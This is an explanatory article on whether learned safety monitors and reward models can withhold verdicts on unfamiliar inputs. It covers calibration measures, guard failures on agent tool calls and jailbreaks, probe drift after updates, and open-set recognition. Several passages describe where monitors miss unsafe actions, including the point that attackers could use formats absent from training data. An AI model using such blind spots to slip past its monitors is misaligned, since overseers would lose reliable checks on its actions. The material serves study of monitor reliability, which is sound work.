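# Can learned monitors and reward models know when to abstain?

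## What does it mean for a monitor or reward model to abstain?

Developers usually pair large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, with smaller learned models that check or grade their output. A *safety monitor* is a learned classifier that judges whether a prompt, a response or a model's action is safe. A *reward model* learns from human preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train a language model or to select among its drafts. Both learn from limited data, and both return an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in that data. To *abstain* is to withhold the verdict or the score. In the 1950s, statisticians worked out rules for classifiers that may decline to answer, and much of the later theory developed around image classifiers.

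### What the models compute

A *guard model* is a safety monitor built from a language model. It reads text and outputs a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category of harm if the verdict is "unsafe". Suppose a company trains a guard on labeled questions and replies from English chatbot conversations, then turns its chatbot into an agent, a model that acts by calling other programs. The guard now receives tool calls, which are structured text naming a program and listing its arguments. One might tell a database to delete a table of customer records. The guard must still output "safe" or "unsafe", even though nothing in its training data looked like this.

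A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a *logit*. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way to get a probability from a guard model. The method keeps only the logits of the two label words and applies the *softmax*, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the two exponentials.

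p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the logits are 6 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe", a softmax over the two labels gives "safe" a probability of 0.98. Logits of −6 and −10 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. In the second case, thousands of other words may have scored higher than both labels, which would hint that neither label fits, but the softmax discards this information. The two probabilities always sum to one, even for a tool call that fits neither label, and they need not be equal.

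Chat guards often miss unsafe tool calls. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on single tool calls from agents' logs. Llama Guard 3, a widely used open guard, caught 81% of the unsafe calls in logs from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious user requests. It caught only 15% on ASB and 22% on AgentDojo, where instructions planted by a third party can hijack a harmless task. Qwen3Guard caught 85% on AgentHarm, 8% on ASB and 2% on AgentDojo. All three sets consist of tool calls, so the format alone cannot explain the drop. When the user's own request is malicious, the guard still sees the kind of text it was trained on. The figures count only verdicts, so they don't show how confident the guards were when they missed unsafe calls.

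An unexpected format can also stop a guardrail from working at all. According to *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the ToolSafe code looks for text markers around each tool call, but GPT-5.1 tends to write its calls another way. The parser therefore ignored most of them, and the agent stopped after a few rounds. A parser that finds no match at least fails visibly, whereas a softmax returns a number whatever the input.

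An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations instead of the text. The model computes these vectors anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's vector by a learned weight vector, averages the results over the text, adds a constant, and applies the *sigmoid*, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), to get a probability. The sigmoid is a softmax with one of its two logits fixed at zero, so a probe, like a guard, has to divide all the probability between two classes. A probe also depends on one version of the monitored model, a weakness that *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines. After an update, even familiar prompts may produce unfamiliar activations.

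A reward model gives a single score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Most work, including *RewardUQ* (2026), assumes the *Bradley-Terry* model, under which the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the human rater chose. This probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give 0.82, and so do scores of −98 and −99.5. The score has no natural zero, and no value means "neither response resembles the training data".

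### A third outcome

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines an abstaining classifier as a predictor paired with a selection function, which decides whether to release the prediction or return a symbol for "no answer". The simplest selection function compares the larger softmax probability, called the *confidence*, with a threshold. Chow's rule gives the best threshold when the probabilities are correct. Another option is to use a *novelty score*, which is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. For example, the score can rise as the input's likelihood under a generative model falls.

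Abstention can also be built into the classifier. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast models that choose among listed options, distinguishes deferral from explicit abstention. The caller applies deferral after the model has answered and can choose any threshold. Explicit abstention adds "I don't know" to the list of options, and the model learns from its training targets when to pick it. An application can use both at once.

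Both designs differ from a chatbot that replies "I don't know", which is an answer to its user. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats abstention by a text generator as a choice it can make at any token while writing. A monitor makes one decision per input, about words or actions it did not produce, and when it abstains, another part of the system has to handle the missing verdict. A monitor may abstain on a reply in which the chatbot expressed no doubt. From here on, "abstention" means only that a monitor or reward model withholds its verdict or score.

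### Reasons to withhold a verdict

Some cases are ambiguous. If ten labellers judge whether a detailed poisoning scene for a crime novel is unsafe, they may split six to four, and labelling another thousand scenes would not remove the split. This uncertainty in the outcome itself is called *aleatoric uncertainty*.

In other cases the model lacks data, which creates *epistemic uncertainty*. If the training set held four questions about buying pesticides, the guard has little basis for its verdict on a fifth, and more examples would help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary settles the question about the word. They add that the distinction matters little to someone who is forced to decide,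 but a good deal to someone who may refuse or postpone the decision.

The tool call is a new kind of input. Bayesian treatments usually count uncertainty about such inputs as epistemic. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, call it distributional uncertainty and separate it out because it has a different remedy, which is to collect data from the new source. They also point out that a flat softmax output doesn't show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The problem is worse for the tool call, which may not produce a flat output at all.

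The boundaries between these reasons are not firm. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping classes can become separable once the classifier receives one more feature. A command to delete files, for example, may be ambiguous until the monitor also sees the user's instruction. Papers also differ on how to classify a model that is too simple for its task. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats this case as "ambiguity rejection" rather than "novelty rejection", because more data would not fix it, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the uncertainty epistemic.

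An input from a different distribution than the training data is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs do not. For the chat guard, an English conversation about a type of fraud that appeared last month is near-OOD, and a tool call made of codes and brackets is far-OOD. A tool call whose arguments contain a whole English email is in between. A novelty score is most likely to fail to flag near-OOD inputs, because they differ so little from the training data on the surface.

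### Measures, on ten cases

The following ten cases are invented. The guard gives a verdict on each text, and its confidence is the larger of its two probabilities.

| Case | Text | Verdict | Correct label | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a cake recipe | safe | safe | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | Request for bomb-making steps | unsafe | unsafe | 0.99 | yes |
| 3 | Request to summarise a news story | safe | safe | 0.98 | yes |
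| 4 | Threat against a neighbour | unsafe | unsafe | 0.98 | yes |
| 5 | Chemistry homework question | safe | safe | 0.97 | yes |
| 6 | Tool call that drops a customer table | safe | unsafe | 0.96 | no |
| 7 | Request for a phishing email | unsafe | unsafe | 0.95 | yes |
| 8 | Question about a painkiller dose | safe | safe | 0.94 | yes |
| 9 | Tool call that mails out a password file | safe | unsafe | 0.92 | no |
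| 10 | Poisoning scene for a crime novel | unsafe | safe | 0.91 | no |

*Calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by confidence and averages the bins' gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. With ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1, all these cases fall in the top one. Their mean confidence is 0.959 and their accuracy is 0.7, so the calibration error is about 26 percentage points, which is very large.

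*AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the positive cases are the wrong verdicts, and lower confidence gives a higher score. Three wrong and seven right verdicts make 21 pairs. The wrong verdict has the lower confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90, where chance would give 0.5. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* is the share of negatives a system flags when it is set to catch 95% of the positives. With only three errors, the guard has to catch all three to reach 95%. It must then abstain whenever its confidence is 0.96 or lower, which also withholds two of the seven correct verdicts (cases 7 and 8), or 29%.

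*Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Without abstention, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. A threshold of 0.93 withholds the verdicts on cases 9 and 10, for 80% coverage and 12.5% risk. A threshold of 0.97 leaves five verdicts, all correct. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all ten possible coverages, which is 0.096 here. A perfect ordering of these verdicts would score 0.065, and a random one would average 0.30.

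So the guard ranks its errors well but is badly calibrated. The usual fix, *temperature scaling*, divides both logits by a constant. Dividing by 3.5 lowers the ten confidences to between 0.66 and 0.79 and cuts the calibration error to 12%. It doesn't change the order of the cases, the AUROC, the AURC or any achievable pair of coverage and risk. More generally, Rabanser notes that no calibration method that preserves the ordering can fix ranking errors.

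Calibration still matters when someone sets a threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful message is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the formula from Allahyar and colleagues puts the blocking threshold at a probability of "unsafe" of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. That threshold is right only if one in ten messages given a probability of 0.1 is actually unsafe.

The measures also diverge for real guards. Liu and colleagues tested the guard WildGuard on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It reached an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were right) but had a calibration error of 34.9%. On the standard definitions, that F1 score allows at most about 13% wrong verdicts, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the calibration error. A good part of it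 must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Coverage can also be low. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), a separate model estimated whether Qwen3Guard's verdicts were right. On 13 pooled datasets, it could let about 36% of the verdicts pass at a selective risk of 10%, and the rest would have needed some further treatment.

The meaning of "positive" varies between studies. In OOD detection, the positives are the unfamiliar inputs. In tests of a monitor's own verdicts, they are the unsafe inputs, so the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags.

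### What happens to a withheld case

A system can block whatever its monitor abstains on, but this also blocks some users' harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a monitor that checks a coding agent's tool calls. A fast first stage, told to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower stage that reasons about each flagged call cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, on a small set of 52 real cases. A wrong block does fairly little harm in that system because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

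Allowing cases where the monitor abstains avoids inconveniencing users, but it gives attackers the obvious plan of writing requests in a format absent from the monitor's training data.

To *defer* is to abstain and pass the input to a stronger model or a person. A stronger model adds expense and delay to each deferred case. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases, those with middling probe scores, to a full language model and got a lower error rate than with either model alone, though with wide error bars. People are slower, and they tire. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The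 testers' refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, sending every doubtful case to a person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

When a reward model abstains during training, usually no person is waiting for its answer, so the developer can drop the training signal. *RewardUQ* lists several methods that filter out responses with uncertain rewards, and others that keep those responses but subtract a penalty from their rewards. The language model learns nothing from a dropped response, and filtering is likely to remove unusual responses first, including good ones. Sending uncertain responses to human raters instead would recover the signal, but it would require more of the costly annotation that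 reward models exist to avoid.

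## Why are safety monitors confident on unfamiliar inputs?

Deferral only helps if a monitor is less confident on the inputs it is likely to get wrong. Training tends to lower confidence on such inputs when the text is of a familiar kind, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. It doesn't have this effect on unfamiliar text, and some networks even become more confident as inputs get further from the training data.

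### What training leaves open

A guard model or probe usually learns by minimising *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. With two labels, this loss is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the correct label's logit minus the other label's. The loss is 0.127 when d is 2, 0.018 when d is 4 and 0.0003 when d is 8. Because the loss keeps falling as d grows, training keeps increasing d even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Early stopping and penalties on large weights limit this growth but don't reverse it.

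The loss sums these penalties over the training examples only. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) points out that training need not constrain a network's output outside the training data. Two guards could give the same outputs on every training conversation, and so have the same training loss, but still give opposite verdicts, both with 0.99 confidence, on a new tool call that drops a customer table. Reward models have the same problem, since their loss covers only the response pairs in the preference data.

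A linear probe can be confident on unfamiliar inputs because its output depends only on an activation's position along one direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the probe has weight vector (1, 0) and no bias. The activation (4, 0) gets a probability of σ(4), or about 0.98. So does (4, 1000), even if the second coordinate never went above 5 in training, because a shift at right angles to the weight vector doesn't change the output.

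### Confidence far from the data

A stronger result holds for *ReLU networks*, a large class of networks made of linear layers with the function max(0, t) between them. This function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident along almost every straight line leading away from the origin.

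The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α traces a path that can't return to a region after leaving it, because the regions are convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually stays in one. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the two fastest-growing logits change at exactly the same rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the top class's softmax probability tends to 1.

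Suppose that in the last region the logits are 0.9α − 1 for "safe" and 0.4α + 2 for "unsafe". The final column divides both logits by a temperature of 3.5.

| α | "Safe" logit | "Unsafe" logit | Gap | Probability of "safe" | With temperature 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 35 | 18 | 17 | above 0.9999 | 0.992 |
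| 80 | 71 | 34 | 37 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The temperature only delays the rise. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because far enough out the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1.

To test this, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until an image classifier was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, and the theorem strictly applies only where inputs can grow without bound. But when the researchers projected the scaled noise back into the valid range, the four networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

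The problem is milder with ordinary unfamiliar photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. Confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, which is some signal, but a weak one given that house numbers have nothing in common with the training classes.

The same researchers then trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes on noise images and on the highest-confidence images they could find near them. For the CIFAR-10 network, mean confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. Its confidence fell to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. In this case, training on noise fixed much of the far-OOD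 problem but none of the near-OOD problem.

Some classifiers avoid the far-OOD problem by design. In a *radial basis function* network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms, and each term shrinks as the input moves away from a stored training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the network gives the classes about equal probability. Hein and colleagues also prove this, and say that getting the same guarantee for a class of ordinary neural networks is an open problem.

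The theorem doesn't apply directly to guard models, because they are transformers. Their input is tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a prompt can't be multiplied by 40. Transformers also use *layer normalisation* or a close variant. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from an activation vector and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the vector by 40 doesn't change the result. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single such layer, anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network, keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof covers regression networks trained to convergence, which are quite different from guard models, but small finite networks behaved as it predicts.

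A bounded output can still be confident. A logit gap of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, and the proof doesn't show that the gap shrinks toward zero on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments, the outputs of normalised networks levelled off outside the training range. Normalisation also discards the size of the vector, which might have marked the input as unusual. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) describes a small pixel-counting transformer in which unfamiliar inputs produced activation vectors with unusual variances, which layer normalisation turned into wrong counts. Normalisation therefore removes the guarantee that a guard model will be extremely confident far from its training data, but it provides no mechanism for making the model uncertain there.

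### Shortcuts

A guard's behavior on a new kind of text depends on which features it has learned to use. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label is about. Separating the classes by a shortcut can lower cross-entropy just as much as separating them by actual harm. If most of the unsafe training examples contain words about weapons, drugs or hatred, the absence of such words becomes strong evidence for "safe". A tool call that deletes customer records contains none of these words, so the guard may confidently label it safe.

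Liu and colleagues ran two small tests of whether guards rely on shortcuts. In the first, they gave six guards a prompt containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The effect of that word varied a lot between guards. The original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" dropped from 76% to 18%, although the word alone contains no request. The probability dropped from 53% to 17% for one of Nvidia's two Aegis guards, from 91% to 53% for Llama Guard 3, and only from 99.5% to 92% for WildGuard.

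In the second test, three Llama Guard models judged a chatbot's response that had been replaced with a space. An empty response is harmless whatever the user asked for. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% for each model with 100 safe prompts, but with 100 unsafe prompts it was 29% for the first Llama Guard, 22% for the second and 16% for the third. The guards were largely judging the prompt, which would work well in training if harmful responses mostly follow harmful requests, but would fail on a chatbot that refuses those requests.

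If monitors use the absence of danger signs as a shortcut, most of their errors should be harmful inputs labeled safe. The same paper's error rates for the Llama Guard models fit this prediction. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the first Llama Guard flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts and missed 53% of the harmful ones. The pattern held on most of the datasets. A guard with a deliberately high threshold for flagging prompts would also produce it, so it doesn't prove that shortcuts are the cause.

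### Nine guard models from 2023 and 2024

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve datasets. All nine could judge responses, and six could also judge prompts. The researchers reduced every task to a choice between safe and unsafe and sorted the verdicts into fifteen bins by confidence.

Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one large prompt set with 90% to 100% confidence. The paper finds that guards in general "tend to make overconfident predictions", but its appendix lists three of the nine as exceptions, the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge. Average calibration error on the public prompt sets ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard. On responses, the average ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a guard from the HarmBench project.

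Error varied widely across the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. It was still 19.7% on the test part of WildGuardMix, the collection WildGuard's training data came from, so unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain this guard's error.

Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard's error of 34.9% on these prompts, mentioned earlier, was the lowest of the six guards, and the others ranged from 40% to 69%. When the guards judged the responses to those attacks, the errors ranged from 12% to 31%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the training data than the responses do. They also checked whether long prompts caused the errors. For two Llama Guard models, the error was above 50% at every length, and for Llama Guard 3 it was lowest on the longest prompts.

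A further test grouped the responses by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. The first Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's own models, so familiarity with their style may explain the difference. However, each group had only 33 to 69 responses, and the guard's F1 score was lowest on Llama 2, even though its calibration was much better there than on Solar.

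### What rescaling can repair

The developer chooses the constant for temperature scaling by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples that the guard did not train on. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, and applied it to the other datasets. The gains on prompts were small. Llama Guard's average error fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, WildGuard's fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's did not change. On responses, the method lowered the error of eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, but raised the error of MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident, by 3.1 points.

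A temperature fitted on similar data works better. With 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training data, Llama Guard's calibration error on that collection's test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature reduced it only to 26.0%. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports much larger gains for six general-purpose language models used as moderators. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of a pool of seven benchmarks and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data were of the same kind. A developer facing a new kind of input has no such data to fit on. There is also no safe default, because the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across the models.

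Even a perfectly chosen temperature doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, as the ten-case example showed. If d is now the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, a two-label guard's confidence is σ(|d|) before scaling and σ(|d|/T) after. Both increase with |d|, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at any T. Any threshold that withholds the guard's wrong verdict on the table-dropping tool call therefore also withholds its correct but less confident verdict on the painkiller question. (With three or more labels, scaling can change the order somewhat, because the softmax then depends on several gaps.) Changing the order requires information from another source, such as the separate model that *CorrectGuard* uses to estimate whether a verdict is right.

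*Contextual calibration* tries to remove a guard's bias toward one label without using labelled data. The developer gives the guard a text without content, such as a single space, and records its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The method then divides the guard's probabilities for each real input by the recorded ones. For a single space, WildGuard gives a probability of 99.5% for "safe" and 0.5% for "unsafe". If it rates a prompt 99% safe and 1% unsafe, the calibrated scores are 0.99/0.995, or about 1, for "safe" and 0.01/0.005, or 2, for "unsafe", so the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

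This arithmetic explains the odd results for WildGuard. Contextual calibration cut its error to 0.2% and 0.1% on two sets containing only harmful prompts, where calling everything unsafe is correct. On OpenAI's moderation data, where most prompts are harmless, its error rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The other five guards improved slightly on average, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The method helped more on jailbreaks, where Llama Guard 2's error fell from 59.6% to 35.0%, although one Aegis guard got worse by 14 points. It made seven of the nine guards worse at classifying responses.

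Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can change both the verdicts and which ones have the lowest confidence. But in terms of logits, it subtracts the same amount from d for every input, whether familiar or unfamiliar, so it doesn't change how inputs rank by their probability of being unsafe.

### Newer guards on unfamiliar formats and domains

Calibration on familiar kinds of text has improved since 2024. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured a calibration error of between 2% and 9% for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on eight standard tests of prompts and responses. Its error on the WildGuardMix prompts was 6%, while the best 2024 guard had 8% and most had around 20% or more. However, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was considerably worse calibrated than LLaDA-Guard, which has a different design, and more prone to errors at above 90% confidence.

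The improvement doesn't carry over to unfamiliar formats. Pham and colleagues ran the same small Qwen3Guard on logs of agents' actions and on two benchmarks in which the guard must apply a written policy supplied with the input. Its calibration error was 49% on the agent logs and about 40% on each policy benchmark. Its F1 score on the agent logs was under 10%, so most of the calibration error there is probably overconfidence. Specialised guards were also poorly calibrated outside their specialty. PolicyGuard, trained to detect policy violations, had calibration errors of 15% and 8% on the policy benchmarks and 45% on the agent logs. All six open guards tested had errors above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks.

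That paper's remedy is to change how the guard is trained. The researchers took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats, including conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. One part of the training loss pulls together the guard's internal representations of the same case in different formats. Another part penalizes the guard when its confidence differs from a target, which is the average probability it gives to the correct label when the case appears in the other formats. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, the target is 0.6, and a confidence of 0.98 on the remaining version is penalized. Confidence below the target is penalized less than confidence above it.

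After this training, the small guard's calibration error averaged 7.9% across the three benchmarks. Without the confidence target, it averaged 30% with almost the same F1 scores, so more accurate verdicts alone don't explain the improvement. Temperature scaling reduced that version's average error to 18.5%, and contextual calibration reduced it to 15.3%. Thermometer, which learns how to set the temperature, reduced it to 10.3%, so much of the improvement was possible without the confidence target.

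The training data included agent logs, though in a different layout from the benchmark's, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the guard is robust to entirely new domains or tools. Training of this kind makes more formats familiar, but it doesn't guarantee that the guard will work on formats it hasn't seen.

Unfamiliar subject matter also causes large failures. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples that language models wrote to match more than 150 real safety policies in eight domains. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 83.5% on cybersecurity but 5.3% on material based on the EU's AI Act, where it caught about 4% of the violations. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, scored 47.8% on the same material. The most consistent guards did far better. For example, the smaller of IBM's two Granite Guardian models scored between 64% and 90% throughout.

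Some of these misses may come from differences in policy. A guard whose list of harms doesn't cover data protection is arguably right to pass a privacy violation. Hu found something similar with Google's ShieldGemma, which covers four types of harm and missed half of the harmful items in a broader test. Either way, the company that deploys the guard can't tell from a "safe" output whether the content is harmless or just not on the guard's list. Kang and colleagues did not measure confidence, partly because several commercial guards don't report it.

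All of Hu's items are in English, so they can't show how confident the same guards would be in a language missing from their safety training.

### Probes on an updated model

Updating a model can make even familiar prompts unfamiliar to an activation probe that monitors it. To measure how much updates degrade probes, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and applied twelve kinds of update to the models. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts the model should refuse. With six layers and five training runs for each probe, the experiment produced 2,520 usable comparisons.

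*Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. *Fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on new data, caused a drop of that size in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven, the AUROC ended below 0.70, the study's cutoff for a usable probe. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

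Fine-tuning mostly preserved the information, since probes retrained on the new activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The model now encoded the distinction along a slightly different direction from the one the old probes used. These results concern ranking and detection, so they don't establish that the outdated probes were also overconfident. But an outdated probe still uses the same formula to convert a shifted activation into a probability, so a developer can't count on low confidence as a warning.

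The developer can repair the probes without retraining them, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Each probe then reads the mapped activations. In a targeted test, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the personal-information probes returned to about 0.86, as good as before the update. The method works because the developer knows that the model has changed and can still run the old version. When users start sending a new kind of text, the monitor's operator doesn't know that the inputs have changed and has no old version of them to compare.

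## Can open-set recognition flag inputs of an unknown kind?

If a monitor isn't told that a text is of a new kind, it has to detect this from the text itself. *Open-set recognition* is classification in which test inputs may belong to classes absent from training, and the classifier should label those inputs unknown. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, give the classifier two outputs, the usual probability for each known class and a score for whether the input belongs to any known class. In a typical test, researchers train a network on six of the ten handwritten digits and then show it all ten. The methods were developed for image classifiers and have a much shorter record on text.

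### Open space risk

A classifier labels every point of its input space, and most of that space contains no training data. In 2013, Scheirer and co-authors proposed counting this against the classifier, which *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) credits as the first formal definition of the problem. They call the region far from all training examples *open space*, O. If f(x) is 1 wherever the classifier assigns a given class and 0 elsewhere, the *open space risk* is

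R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where S is a large region containing both the training examples and the open space. The ratio is the share of the class's territory that lies far from any example. Training should then minimise R_O(f) + λR_ε(f), as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) writes it, where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts.

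The linear probe with weight vector (1, 0) has an open space risk close to 1 because it assigns one class the whole half-plane on one side of its boundary, and the training activations fill only a small part of that half-plane. For linear classifiers, Scheirer and co-authors added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the class occupies a strip. If the strip covers first coordinates from 0 to 8, the activation (1000, 0) falls outside it. But (4, 1000) is still inside because the strip is unbounded along the second coordinate, which the survey identifies as the method's limit.

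The definition is hard to apply. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) calls it qualitative, since nobody knows during training where the unknown classes lie. The definition also doesn't specify how to measure "far", or in which space. For a neural network, the distance could be between raw inputs or between activations at any layer.

### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) used a network's logits to detect unknown inputs. Their method, OpenMax, replaces a trained network's softmax with a function that has an extra "unknown" class, without retraining the network. They observed that a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not the logit for baseballs. An unrelated image that the network labels "hammerhead" often lacks this pattern in the other logits.

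Before use, the developer averages the logit vectors of the training images in each class that the network classified correctly. This gives one mean vector per class. The developer then measures the distance from each of those images to its class mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The Weibull is a standard model for extreme values, and Bendale and Boult fitted it to the 20 largest distances in each class. For class j, the fit gives the probability that an input at distance d from the mean is an outlier:

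F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j)

Here τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape. The probability is near zero for ordinary members of the class and approaches one beyond the most distant training images.

When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them (ten, in the paper). The logit v_i of the class in place i is multiplied by a weight

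ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i)

and the amounts removed from all the revised logits add up to the logit of the unknown class. A softmax over the known classes and the unknown one gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F where F stands here, which would penalise inputs for being close to the mean. The accompanying text describes the version above.)

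Suppose a photograph of an unknown fish gets a logit of 12 for "hammerhead", 8 for "great white shark" and 0 for the other 998 classes. The softmax gives "hammerhead" a probability of 0.98. If the outlier probabilities for the two sharks are 0.9 and 0.95, OpenMax multiplies their logits by 0.19 and 0.24, which reduces them to 2.28 and 1.92. The 15.8 removed from the two logits becomes the logit of the unknown class, which gets a probability above 0.999. For a typical hammerhead, the outlier probability for the top class would be near zero, so that class's logit would barely change.

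Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs from known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are meaningless to people but get a confident label. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a threshold on the softmax probability did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. A longer Weibull tail rejected more of the unknown images but also more of the known ones. They suggest choosing such settings with a search that includes sample images from outside the known classes, so the method does use some guess about what the unknowns look like.

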